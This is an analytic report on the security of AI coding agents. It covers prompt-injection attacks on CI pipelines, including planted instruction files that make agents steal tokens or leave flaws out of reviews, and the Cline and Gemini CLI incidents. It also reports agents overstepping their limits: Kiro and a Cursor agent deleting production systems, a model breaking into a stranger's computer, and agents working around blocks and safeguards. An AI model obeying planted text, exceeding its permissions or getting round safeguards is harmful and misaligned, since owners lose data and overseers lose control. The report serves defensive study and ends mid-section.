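The confirmed flaws amount to 3.7% of the workflows in the sample. The sample includes only workflows that use a ready-made AI step (an "action" in GitHub's terms) and that GitHub's code search could find, so the figure does not represent all build pipelines. It also excludes private company repositories, which probably hold most of the valuable credentials.

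The flaws were also very unevenly spread. Dividing the confirmed flaws by the number of workflows that use each action gives very different rates:

| Action | Workflows in the sample | Confirmed flaws | Share | Had its own check on who can start it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Action | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% | Yes |
| Codex Action | 492 | 14 | 2.8% | Yes |
| Claude Code Base Action | 227 | 20 | 8.8% | No |
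| Gemini CLI Action | 244 | 31 | 12.7% | No |
| GitHub's AI Inference | 795 | 393 | 49.4% | No |

The two actions with a built-in check have the lowest rates. The check may not be the reason, because people use these actions for different jobs, and GitHub's faulty template accounts for many of the AI Inference cases. Still, the pattern fits the wider finding that developers rarely add a check themselves. Only 56 of the 881 workflows added an effective one.

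The overall figure could overstate or understate the danger. The researchers confirmed the flaws by reading rather than by attacking anyone, and some of the workflows may never run. Of the 343 new flaws, 156 were in repositories with no stars (GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark) and no record of a successful run. The tool also missed some real flaws; the researchers found 13 in a sample of 400 warnings that only other tools had raised.

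The sample is also quickly becoming outdated. In September 2026, another study's search found about 30,300 workflow files that mention Claude Code Action, nearly six times as many as in this sample. This study is better evidence that the problem exists in real projects, and of which designs lead to it, than of how many projects have it today.

### Attacks on live pipelines

Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) reported that September search in *GitInject*, for which they also attacked working pipelines of their own. For each run, their software created a new GitHub repository, installed a workflow, posted the malicious text, checked the result and deleted the repository.

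The tests covered four coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline) in five workflows that started without anyone's approval. They used the suppliers' published configurations, except that the event that started the Gemini workflow was changed to give it access to stored secrets when an outsider proposed a change. Google documents this option but warns about it.

The researchers tried 23 combinations of attack and workflow, and 15 succeeded with at least one model. Stealing credentials succeeded in 5 of 10 combinations, making a reviewer overlook a flaw in 5 of 6, finding private information in 1 of 3, and running up the owner's bill in all 4. They ran each test five times, and on GitHub each test gave the same result every time. Five failures in a row are still consistent with an attack that works up to 43% of the time.

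#### Instruction files in a proposed change

The models' behavior depended heavily on how the text reached them. Six of the nine models refused every attempt to steal secrets or bias a review through the text of an issue or pull request. But an outsider can include an agent's instruction file in a proposed change. The pipeline fetches the change for review, and the agent loads the file as if the project's owners had written it. Seven of the nine models then followed the file's instructions.

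In one test, the proposed change contained a security flaw, and its instruction file included a note to the reviewer that another team handled that kind of problem. Claude left the flaw out of its review, although it had reported the same flaw when the file was absent. The wording of the attacks hardly mattered in tests with one Claude model, where ten rewordings of two attacks all worked when placed in the instruction file but failed when placed in the pull request's description.

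#### Why simulations gave the wrong answer

Researchers often test agents in simulations, where a command returns an answer that a programmer prepared. Isbarov and colleagues compared predictions from three simulations with their own live results on 69 attack routes, 14 of which had worked. AgentDojo predicted failure for 10 of those 14 and success for 8 of the 55 that had failed. InjecAgent and ToolEmu predicted failure for all 69, so they were right 80% of the time but missed all 14 attacks that had worked.

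The researchers argue that whether an attack succeeds depends on details of the real runner. The usual step for fetching a project's code leaves the repository token on disk, where an agent that follows planted text can find it, but a simulated disk contains no such token. Real sandboxes and network limits also block some attacks that would succeed in a simulation.

GitHub's own rules can also affect whether an attack works. One attack, through the logs of a failed test, worked five times out of five from the repository owner's account, but the workflow never started when the attack came from an outsider's account. These three simulators were not designed for pipelines, and one that included such details would presumably do better.

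### The Cline release of February 2026

Cline is an open-source coding agent that runs in an editor or from the command line. On December 21, 2025, its developers added a workflow in which Claude sorted incoming GitHub issues. They had set the action's access check to allow everyone, so anyone with a GitHub account could start the workflow. Claude could also run any command on the runner.

The issue-sorting workflow's own repository token could read the code and edit issues but not change the code. The danger came from the build cache, which the workflow shared with the job that published Cline's nightly test versions. Someone who controlled the workflow could alter files in the cache to steal the nightly job's publishing tokens, which could also publish Cline's ordinary releases.

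Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the flaw to Cline on January 1, 2026, and tried several more times to reach the company. He published it on February 9 in *Clinejection*. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began to replace its credentials. According to Cline's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), staff deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one working. They had checked a management page that showed no active tokens.

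On February 10, an anonymous emailer told Khan they had Cline tokens that still worked. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied the next day that it had revoked all of them. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17, someone used an npm token that was still valid to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool.

The Cline release was available for about eight hours. StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads, according to The Hacker News, although one person or build system can download a package several times. The release installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent that runs on the user's own machine, but didn't start OpenClaw's background service. Cline's own program was identical to the previous version.

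#### What remains an inference

Cline has established that someone published the release without authorisation, which token they used and what the release contained. Khan reproduced the initial attack in a copy of the repository, which shows that the issue-sorting workflow had a serious flaw. But neither Rizwan nor Khan shows that the person who published the release, or whoever supplied the token, got the token by planting text in an issue.

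The circumstantial evidence is fairly good. Khan found suspicious failures in Cline's nightly job between January 31 and February 3, of a kind that cache tampering can cause. Khan called the issue-sorting workflow the most obvious way in but said it was unclear whether the intruder had used it. Khan wrote only that the publisher was "presumably" someone who had exploited the same issue. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states the connection as fact, but Khan's more cautious wording fits the evidence better.

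In either case, the release depended on standing privilege. The token kept working for eight days after Cline thought it had revoked it. Cline no longer uses long-lived npm tokens, and it now tests whether an old credential still works instead of relying on a dashboard.

### Gemini CLI's trusted folders

In the *GitInject* tests, the model read the attacker's file and followed the instructions in it. With Google's Gemini CLI, a file could take effect without the model's involvement. Older versions automatically trusted a project's folder when run in a pipeline, where nobody is present to approve it. An outsider could therefore propose a change containing hostile settings, and the agent would load them when reviewing the change.

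GitHub Advisory Database's *Gemini CLI* (2026), which carries Google's advisory of April 24, warns that this could let an attacker run code on the runner. Novee Security, which reported the flaw, said the code ran on the host before the agent's sandbox started, according to The Hacker News (2026). The flaw could therefore be exploited even if the model resisted every planted instruction.

The advisory also covers a flaw in how Gemini CLI applied its list of approved commands. If a team had turned off approval prompts, the agent ignored the details of the list, so allowing one harmless command allowed any command. Even a careful list would not have protected such a team when the agent sorted issues submitted by strangers.

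Google fixed both problems in version 0.39.1. The agent now loads a folder's settings in a pipeline only if the team has marked the folder as trusted. It also follows the list of approved commands even when prompts are off. Google Cloud's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026), the official record of the trusted-folder flaw, gives it the maximum severity score of 10. As of June 24, the record listed no known exploitation.

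Much of the fix is still up to each team. After the update, a pipeline that relied on automatic trust no longer loads its settings, and the quickest repair is to mark the folder as trusted. Google asks teams that handle untrusted text to secure the workflow first. A team that trusts the folder without securing the workflow restores the old behaviour.

### Resistant models or narrower permissions

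There is good evidence that models have become better at ignoring planted text. Researchers at the security company Radware and the Technion, an Israeli university, searched 145 million items on GitHub for hidden text aimed at AI agents. They found 43 malicious examples and tested them on five models, according to HeadTopics' *GitHubに「人には見えない隠し文字」 小型AIの操作狙うものも……1億4500万件を調査*. Four never followed the instructions, while the fifth, a small, fast model, followed 8 of the 43. In the *GitInject* tests, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted even the instruction files, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did not. Newer models have since replaced all three.

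But a model that resists one attack may not resist another. The Claude models that Isbarov and colleagues tested refused to hand over a token when an issue contained a request for it. In every one of Khan's attempts, Claude Opus 4.5 followed an instruction to install what looked like a helper program. A request that resembles ordinary work is harder to recognise as an attack. Teams also tend to choose small models for sorting large numbers of issues, and the small model did worst in the Radware study.

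Attackers can also try repeatedly. If a model followed one planted instruction in 100, and each attempt were independent, someone who opened 100 issues would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. Assuming independence is probably too pessimistic, since rewording made no difference in *GitInject*, but attackers can still try a different text when one fails.

For narrower permissions and other limits on the workflow, the most direct evidence also comes from Isbarov and colleagues, who tried several on nine attacks and five ordinary reviews:

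| Change to the workflow | Attacks that still worked, of 9 | Ordinary reviews that still worked, of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 |
| Stop saving the repository token to disk | 6 | 5 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 | 4 |
| Remove Markdown files, including instruction files, from the proposed change | 3 | 4 |
| All three of these | 2 | 4 |
| Run only for trusted authors | 0 | 4 |

Removing the saved token is clearly worth doing, since it stopped three attacks and had no downside. Running the agent only for trusted authors stopped all nine, but it also meant the agent no longer reviewed changes from strangers, which may have been the reason for having it. Cline faced the same conflict with an agent meant to answer the public.

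Permissions can also allow more access than they appear to. Cline's issue-sorting job had a restricted token but could still reach the publishing credentials through the cache. Levi's *GitLost* describes a public issue that led GitHub's own agent to use its existing access to reveal data from private repositories in the same organisation.

Narrower permissions therefore protect against theft better than a model's resistance to malicious instructions does. They work whatever the model does with the untrusted text, and they would also limit the harm from a flaw like the one in Gemini CLI, which bypassed the model. The model's resistance is useful mainly because it makes the remaining attacks fail more often.

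Restricting the agent's tools stopped none of the four attacks that sought a favourable review, because the agent needs no special permission to leave something out. Without permission to merge changes, it still wrote the misleading reviews. A model more resistant to manipulation by untrusted text would help, as would a developer who reads the change before accepting it.

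## How a mistaken repair becomes an outage

Google once accidentally erased the disks of nearly all the machines in its content delivery network, the servers that keep copies of files close to users. According to Perot and Schulman (2018), in *Help protect your datacenters with safety constraints*, an engineer was trying to erase a single rack, but a bug in a query selected the whole network. Users' queries slowed down, Google's internal network became congested, and staff spent two days cleaning up by hand.

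Google also tells this story in its book on site reliability engineering. According to the podcast Coding Blocks, which summarises the chapter, someone ran the erasing process a second time, the software found no machines to erase, and it treated the empty list as an instruction to erase everything. This required only an ordinary program with permission to erase any machine, and no language model was involved.

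Erasing the rack was planned maintenance, but repairs can go wrong in the same way. A mistaken repair is an authorised action, taken to fix a fault, that causes or widens harm with no attacker present. "Authorised" means that the system allowed the action, whether or not anyone wanted it. A repair that fails without doing further harm doesn't count. For example, if an agent restarts a service and the service stays down, the company has lost only a few minutes. Pinning dependencies and screening out strangers' text don't prevent mistaken repairs, because nothing hostile enters the system.

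### How the damage grows

Suppose the disk on the example server fills up again one night, this time because a faulty service is writing the same error message thousands of times a second. The remediation agent finds several large storage volumes that no running container is using, and wrongly concludes that old data has filled the disk. Deleting the volumes would free some space, but the error messages would soon fill it.

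Automation often misdiagnoses a fault because it relies on a sign that used to be dependable. Google describes a large database that ran on machines with 12 disks each. Engineers had deliberately left the first disk in each machine unused. A year later, another program treated an unused first disk as a sign that a machine had no storage set up and was safe to wipe, and it wiped all of the database's data. The loss wasn't permanent because Google had live copies elsewhere.

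The agent on the example server also has the wrong target. The volumes belong to a team that runs its service only during the day, and at night a stopped service looks much like an abandoned one. Perot and Schulman describe a similar mistake with a script that retired old network switches. The data behind the script had changed, so the script matched every load balancer that handled traffic entering Google's data centres. The load balancers kept working only because their retired status had not been sent to them.

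The agent then deletes entire volumes to free a few gigabytes, because its permission covers whole volumes. If the company runs the same agent on forty servers with the same faulty service, the mistake repeats on all of them within minutes. An engineer working by hand would probably hear complaints about the first server before reaching the fifth. Google counts the ability to fix a bug once for everyone as an advantage of shared automation, but the bug also affects everyone until engineers fix it.

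If the company's backups are on the deleted volumes, or if the "ops" account can delete them too, a night's outage may become a permanent loss of data.

If the "ops" account had not kept its standing privilege after the earlier disk shortage, the deletion would have failed, and the wrong diagnosis would have led only to some lost sleep for staff and perhaps a few hours of lost service.

An agent that only gives advice can start the same chain of events if a person follows it. Amazon attributes one outage in its online shop to an engineer who acted on inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon adds that its systems should not have let the engineer's error spread as far as it did.

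### The AWS Cost Explorer outage

The Financial Times reported in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, that Amazon's AI coding agent Kiro had caused a 13-hour outage at AWS in mid-December. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, AWS engineers let Kiro change a system that customers use, and Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer operating it. AWS normally requires a second person's approval, but the engineer didn't need it.

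In its published reply, Amazon blamed the interruption on user error, namely a misconfigured role. It said the outage affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their AWS spending, in one of its 39 regions, and prompted no customer inquiries. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro by default requests approval before acting.

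Both sides agree that the permissions were too broad, and they disagree mainly about whether to blame the agent as well. Amazon called the interruption "brief" but did not give another duration, and it did not deny in its reply that Kiro had deleted the environment.

Accounts also differ on whether there was a second outage. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that there had been at least two, including one that involved Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's AI tools. The employee called them "small but entirely foreseeable". According to The Decoder, Amazon said at first that the second incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". In its published reply, Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Amazon's statements could both be true if the fault was in a system outside AWS, but the public evidence doesn't settle it. Amazon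 does confirm the December outage, and has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

### Whether the AI tool was a cause

Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, or with no tool at all. Set out in full, the argument is roughly this:

1. The engineer's role allowed whoever used it to delete the environment.
2. So a person or an ordinary script with that role could have deleted it too.
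3. If another user of the role could have caused the same outage, the one that did cause it is not to blame.
4. So the misconfigured role caused the outage, and AI did not.

Nobody disputes the first premise.

The second claim is true of permissions, but it leaves open how likely anyone else was to do the same thing. *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* (The Verge, 2026) accepts the claim but suggests that an engineer probably would not deliberately scrap and rebuild a system except in dire circumstances. That may underrate how normal rebuilding is, since it is the usual way to upgrade a container. Kiro may have applied a standard method in the wrong place.

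The argument fails at its third premise. A role determines which actions are possible, and its user chooses among them. Suppose an engineer would wrongly delete an environment once in 10,000 tasks, and an agent with the same role once in 500. Over 1,000 tasks, the company should expect 0.1 deletions from the engineer and two from the agent. Because they have the same role, the twentyfold difference comes entirely from their choices. These rates are invented, and the real ones might favour the agent. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. That is the right kind of claim, but Amazon published no rates to support it.

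The third premise would also excuse a careless engineer who deleted the environment by hand, since someone else with the same role could have done it too, and few employers would accept that excuse.

So the role was a cause of the outage, and Kiro's choice was probably another. Amazon's point about the role is more useful for prevention, because a narrower role would have stopped the deletion whether Kiro or a person chose it. If Kiro asks for approval by default, a person either approved the deletion or had turned the prompts off. Neither Amazon nor the newspaper's sources are reported as saying which.

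### PocketOS

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings. The AI Incident Database identifies the agent as Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gives the company's account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. It needed a Railway token to do this, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. The deletion took nine seconds. The volume contained the production data, and Crane says that Railway kept the volume's backups on the volume itself.

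When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether the two environments shared the volume. The model composed this explanation afterwards, so it isn't a reliable record of why the agent acted, but a wrong guess about the target does fit the facts. The agent also quoted a rule that it should never run destructive Git commands unless asked. The rule was only text for the model to read, and nothing at Railway enforced it.

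The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers reconstruct the rest from payment histories, calendars and emails.

#### Whether the data was lost

Crane wrote the post about 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still couldn't tell PocketOS whether it could recover the data. Railway later recovered the data. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that the customer is running again with all of its data. Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*.

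Abdelwahab explains that the deletion made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface, and that Railway also keeps off-site copies in case of disasters. Crane had good reason to think the recent backups were gone, but the lasting harm was much smaller than the post suggests. PocketOS's customers still went more than a day without their recent records.

#### What the token allowed

Crane and Abdelwahab agree that the token had far more power than it needed. Crane says that PocketOS created it only to add and remove web domains, and that Railway gave no warning that the token could also delete volumes. Abdelwahab confirms that the token had the broadest access possible, covering the whole account.

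Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether PocketOS could have chosen a narrower token. Crane says that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to one workspace or one project, and says that customers can restrict a project token to a single environment. Railway also has a separate system, with finer permissions, for outside applications that act on a user's behalf. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious.

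Railway's list is specific and describes its own product, so Crane was probably wrong that no narrower token existed. But Crane has a point about operations, because none of the ordinary tokens that Abdelwahab lists is limited to a kind of action, such as changing domains. If PocketOS needed the token for its live domains, a token restricted to the production environment would have worked and would have reduced the number of things the agent could delete, but the agent could presumably still have used it to delete the production volume. Abdelwahab's statement that the right scope existed therefore seems too generous to Railway.

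The agent's deletion took effect immediately because it was sent by a program. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. Railway has since added the same delay for deletions sent by programs.

Nobody had given the agent the token for this task. If the token had expired after the last domain change, it would not have worked when the agent found it.

Replit's coding agent caused a similar deletion in July 2025, before the one at PocketOS. *The Helpful Agent Problem Part I*, by the data security company Cyera, notes that OWASP's 2026 list of risks from agents includes the Replit case as a failure with no adversary. Cyera argues that security frameworks still treat these failures as edge cases because the frameworks were written mainly with attackers in mind.

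### What Cyera's count of public reports shows

In *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), Cyera also tried to count such failures, starting with 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026. The records came from the AI Incident Database, trackers run by the OECD, safety research, the security press and online discussions of failures in live systems. Cyera used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean the records, select the relevant ones and group them, and its researchers then reviewed the results by hand.

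By "agent-inflicted damage" they mean harm that an AI system causes unintentionally while doing work meant to help an organisation. They report 344 verified cases relevant to businesses, or 4.7% of the records. In 188 of these, an autonomous system directly harmed an organisation with no outside attacker involved. Their breakdown by type is as follows:

| Type of case | Number |
|---|---|
| Deleted data or destroyed code | 65 |
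| Weak access controls, bypassed safeguards or extra privileges | 59 |
| Disrupted services or physical operations | 30 |
| Silently corrupted data or false results | 23 |
| Exposed data or secrets | 22 |
| Financial harm | 19 |

Halamish and Tokarev classify four of these types as real-world damage: deletion, disruption, silent corruption and financial harm. These four types account for 137 cases, nearly half of them deletions. Most of the deletions involved coding agents that didn't have to ask for confirmation.

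The types add up to 218, which matches neither 344 nor 188. Cyera also defines the totals differently in a summary for developers, describing all 344 cases as causing real harm and 188 of them as reaching live systems. These totals are therefore hard to interpret, and the count of 65 deletions is more useful because the meaning of "deletion" is fairly clear.

Only some of the cases are mistaken repairs. The collection also includes robotaxis that stopped and stranded their passengers, and a trading agent that lost 62% of its capital in 17 days. A Sears chatbot's customer records were in a database that anyone could open, which sounds more like a person's mistake in setting it up than something the chatbot did. Many of the deletions may also have happened during ordinary coding rather than during a repair.

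Halamish and Tokarev's descriptions of the two best-known cases raise some doubt about their other examples. They say that PocketOS permanently lost some data, which Railway contradicts, and they describe two AWS outages without mentioning that Amazon denies the second. For less famous cases, often only one side's account is available, such as a user's report on GitHub that Claude Code deleted much of a Windows drive during 40 unattended minutes.

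They found only 27 cases between January and November 2025, followed by a sharp rise from December. They link the rise to the spread of coding agents in companies, which seems right. But nobody knows how many tasks these agents carried out, so the rise doesn't show that agents have become more likely to cause damage on a given task. More people may also have started reporting such cases after the news began covering them.

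Public reports must miss many incidents, since a company that quietly restores a backup has little reason to tell anyone. Surveys give much higher figures. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Agents Cause Cybersecurity Incidents at Two Thirds of Firms* describes research by the Cloud Security Alliance and the vendor Token Security, in which 65% of organisations had suffered at least one incident caused by AI agents in the past year, and 43% reported operational disruption as a result. These figures probably include many minor problems, and both Cyera and Token Security sell products to companies worried about such incidents. Together, the two sources suggest that damage without an attacker is common enough to plan for, but they can't be used to estimate the risk from one agent.

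### How often agents repair faults correctly

Researchers can count both failed and successful repairs by breaking a system on purpose and asking an agent to fix it. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) did this with 90 problems. Each problem ran real applications on Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines, and introduced one or more faults. The agent submitted a diagnosis and then attempted a repair. A language model marked the diagnosis against a checklist and agreed with a human expert on 95 of 100 samples. Software judged the repair by checking whether the fault was gone and the system was healthy again.

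The table gives results for two general coding agents and Stratus, an agent built for operations work. For the last column, the researchers added brief, harmless disturbances like those that live systems always have.

| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both | Both, with disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% | 60.7% | 53.7% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.5% | 54.8% | 39.6% |
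| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 53.3% | 45.9% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 40.4% | 27.4% | 26.7% |

Stronger models have since replaced these, so the percentages are probably too low for the best agents today. The ways the agents failed are more likely to last. All of them tended to treat the first plausible anomaly as the cause, even when it was one of the harmless disturbances. Some found evidence of the real fault and dismissed it because it didn't fit their theory. When the researchers simulated a failing disk, Stratus and Claude Code blamed the application in every run and never proposed examining the disk.

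After misdiagnosing a fault, agents still repaired it between 22% and 62% of the time, depending on the agent and the conditions. When Claude Code ran without disturbances, about one in five of its successful repairs followed a wrong diagnosis. Sometimes the agent recognised a familiar symptom and applied the usual remedy, and sometimes it noticed that the fault was still there and tried something else.

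Retrying repairs improves an agent's score but can be dangerous on a live system. With Sonnet 4.6 and no disturbances, Stratus averaged 3.8 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one. Stratus can undo an attempt before it tries again, which makes retrying safer. An agent without that ability would keep changing a system it had misunderstood, and one of those changes might cause an outage.

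The agents did much worse on the 13 problems of kinds that earlier tests had left out, such as hardware faults and failures with several interacting causes. Claude Code got both the diagnosis and the repair right in 28% of runs on these problems, compared with 61% on problems taken from older tests. Thirteen problems is a small sample, but engineers are least likely to have a script ready for unusual faults.

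#### Many faults at once

*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) used a much harsher test and reported far worse results. It introduced about 60 faults in an hour, keeping about six active at a time, and started each agent every two minutes to deal with whatever it found. Agents earned points for linking alerts to a fault, finding the cause and repairing it. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100, and none repaired more than 2.4% of the faults while they were active.

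That figure is weak evidence of how agents perform under ordinary conditions. The researchers overloaded the agents deliberately, used two models cheap enough to keep each run under $8, and removed each fault after four to twelve minutes whether or not the agent had fixed it. In SREGym, even the fastest agent averaged more than six minutes per problem. One agent in *SRE-Marathon* handled no faults end to end under the full load, but handled 16.7% of them end to end in shorter runs with only five faults. The shorter runs differed in other ways too, so the lighter load may not explain all of the improvement.

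Some agents made the service worse. Tian and colleagues measured how much of the users' traffic failed or was slow, and compared it with a run in which nobody did anything. Users were worse off with the agent in seven of the 19 combinations of method and model. In the worst case, they suffered about 50% more disruption than with no action. Small differences may be chance, since an agent that apparently changed nothing still came out 7% better than no action in one set of runs, but a 50% gap is harder to attribute to chance.

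A rule-based method with no language model also left users 11% worse off, though it had the second-highest overall score. With the newer of the two models, GPT-5.6 Luna, eight of the nine agents left users better off and the ninth made almost no difference. This is some evidence that choosing a better model reduces the harm.

The test also measured how often agents picked the wrong target. One agent made 35% of its changes to services outside the area affected by the fault it was working on, while several others made none. No agent attempted an action that the researchers had forbidden, such as deleting the whole test environment. This is only limited reassurance, because a deletion like the one at PocketOS is rare enough that a few dozen runs would probably not produce one.

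### What faster repair is worth

Google's staff once needed 30 to 90 minutes to switch an advertising database to a standby copy when the main one stopped. After they automated the switch, it took less than 30 seconds in 95% of cases. Google says many of its services could not keep running for long without automation.

Switching to a standby is a well-defined action, and Google's engineers knew in advance what a correct switch looked like. Google advises limiting automatic procedures to well-defined areas because they sometimes make a bad situation worse. Language-model agents, however, are most attractive for faults that nobody has defined.

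Suppose an engineer takes 60 minutes to repair a typical fault and an agent takes 10. Suppose also that the agent succeeds 75% of the time, about as often as the better agents in SREGym, and that when it fails, the engineer starts 10 minutes late. The average saving per fault is:

0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 10 = 35 minutes

If a mistaken repair causes a 13-hour (780-minute) outage, like the one at AWS, the agent still reduces total downtime as long as fewer than about 4.5% of its repairs go wrong this way (35 ÷ 780).

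The result changes if the mistake destroys data. If permanently losing a database does as much harm as 1,000 hours of downtime, the agent must make that mistake less than once in about 1,700 repairs. Neither benchmark is nearly large enough to show that an agent meets this standard. All the inputs except the success rate and the 13 hours are invented, but the gap between the two thresholds is so wide that more realistic numbers would probably not close it.

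The case for faster repair depends heavily on the worst action the agent's permissions allow. Letting the "ops" agent restart a service at three in the morning is worth an occasional mistake, but letting it delete a volume to free disk space probably isn't, because removing temporary files will usually keep the server running until an engineer is awake.

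## Why agents' actions are hard to tell from intrusions and outages

One morning, staff at the company with the example server find that a storage volume has disappeared. The server's only log entry about it shows that the "ops" account deleted the volume at 3:07 a.m. An intruder could have done this, or the remediation agent could have done it, either because it misread a full disk or as part of a correct repair.

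### Three questions about one deletion

An investigator has to establish what happened, which program or person did it, and whether the action was authorised and intended. The log is good evidence of what happened, but it doesn't record intent, and it identifies who acted only by account name. Any program with the right credential can act under an account such as "ops".

Other evidence can help to separate the three explanations:

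| | Intruder | Mistaken agent | Correct repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disk alert before the deletion | None, or one the intruder caused | Genuine | Genuine |
| The agent's record of its task | Missing, altered or full of someone else's instructions | Shows a wrong diagnosis | Shows a right diagnosis |
| Data on the volume | Whatever the intruder wanted gone | Still in use | No longer needed |
| What staff should do first | Isolate the server and revoke its credentials | Stop the agent and restore the data | Nothing |

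If staff mistake an intruder's deletion for an agent's error, they may restore the data to a server that the intruder still controls. If they mistake an agent's error for an intrusion, they may disconnect a server that several teams need and replace credentials that were not stolen. Many companies also have different people handle security incidents, which are breaches of access or data, and outages, which are losses of service, even though a deleted volume can be both.

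The system would also allow requests from an intruder using a stolen "ops" credential, so a passed permission check doesn't show that anyone entitled to use the credential wanted the volume deleted. The investigator still has to find that out.

Intention can also be unclear when the action is plainly an intrusion. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a stranger's computer during a security exercise that Anthropic had meant to keep offline. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, the model gained administrator access and collected further credentials. It considered in only 1% of its reasoning blocks that the computer might belong to an uninvolved party. When Anthropic questioned it afterwards, the model answered 79% of the time that the computer was a target built for the exercise, and otherwise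 that it was a real machine but still part of the exercise.

The computer's owner had suffered an intrusion regardless of what the model believed, and needed to replace the same credentials as after any other break-in. The model's belief matters more to Anthropic, which has to prevent it from happening again.

### A week of alerts from Windows machines

Many companies run endpoint detection software, which watches the programs on a machine and blocks or reports suspicious behaviour. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* examines what one such product recorded on Windows machines over seven days in June 2026. Sophos counted the machines on which its software blocked something that an AI agent had started, directly or through another program. Credential access made up 56.2% of this blocked behaviour, and execution, which means running code in ways that attackers favour, made up 28.8%.

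The most common credential rule, which accounts for 42.6% of that group, blocks programs that decrypt the logins saved in a browser. GStack, a popular pack of skills for coding agents, does this to operate a browser for the user. Sophos considers its example almost certainly harmless but still thinks the rule was right to block it. In another case, Claude Code, running in bypass mode, closed the user's browser and ran a script that read the browser's stored credentials. Sophos also saw Claude Code list the credentials saved in Windows, and says this listing would be enough to get an analyst on a call.

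Some of the alerts occur because the rules are old. Sophos wrote one rule more than five years ago to catch attackers who disguised their commands with unusual text formatting. Coding agents now format some of their commands similarly for harmless reasons, and Sophos has since adjusted the rule.

#### Trying another tool after a block

In one case, OpenAI's Codex tried to download a Python installer from Python's official website. Sophos's software blocked the download because Codex used a built-in Windows tool that attackers also use to fetch malware. Codex tried several variations over ten minutes, then switched to a different built-in tool, which another rule blocked.

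When a step fails, a simple script usually stops or repeats it, while a person reads the error and tries another way. Security analysts have therefore treated a change of method after a block as a sign of a live intruder. A coding agent also tries another way and leaves the same pattern in the records, so analysts can no longer infer much from that pattern alone.

Codex's download was harmless, but the tendency behind it can cause trouble. In October 2026, Anthropic published a report on unintended actions by its models. Most of these actions involved what Anthropic calls persistence, where Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. For example, several models used free link-shortening services to get around a length limit that Anthropic had set as a safeguard. An alert about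 a change of method may therefore be worth reading even when no intruder is involved.

#### What the percentages measure

Sophos's figures are shares of alerts, so the 56.2% is neither a false-alarm rate nor the share of sessions in which agents touch credentials. To calculate a false-alarm rate, Sophos would have had to judge whether the activity behind each alert was harmless, but it describes only selected examples. It also doesn't report how many machines had agents working all week without triggering an alert.

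The shares also depend on which rules one counts. Among Sophos's silent rules, which record behaviour without blocking it, attempts to evade detection made up 38.5% and "command and control" 34.0%. Command and control normally means contact with a server from which an attacker sends instructions, but agents make many ordinary network calls that look similar. The blocked behaviour alone therefore doesn't show that agents mostly resemble credential thieves.

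The data covers one company's customers for one week. Sophos calls it a first pass and says the shift in what its rules catch is not yet large. The report is good evidence that ordinary agent work triggers rules meant to detect intruders, but weak evidence of how often this happens.

### How harmless alerts bury real ones

Even a modest number of extra alerts can matter a great deal, because real intrusions are rare. Suppose a security team uses a rule that catches 95% of intrusions, and that one intrusion a week occurs on the machines it watches. The rule also produces five alerts a week on harmless activity. The chance that any given alert is real is then:

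0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 5) ≈ 16%

The developers now adopt coding agents, and the harmless alerts rise from 5 to 205 a week:

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 205) ≈ 0.5%

The rule still catches 95% of intrusions, but 99.5% of its alerts are now false alarms. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, the work grows from about one hour a week to 34 hours.

These numbers are invented, and one intrusion a week is a lot unless the team watches many companies. With one intrusion a year, the chance that an alert is real would fall from about 0.4% to about 0.009%, or one in 11,000.

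#### What suppression costs

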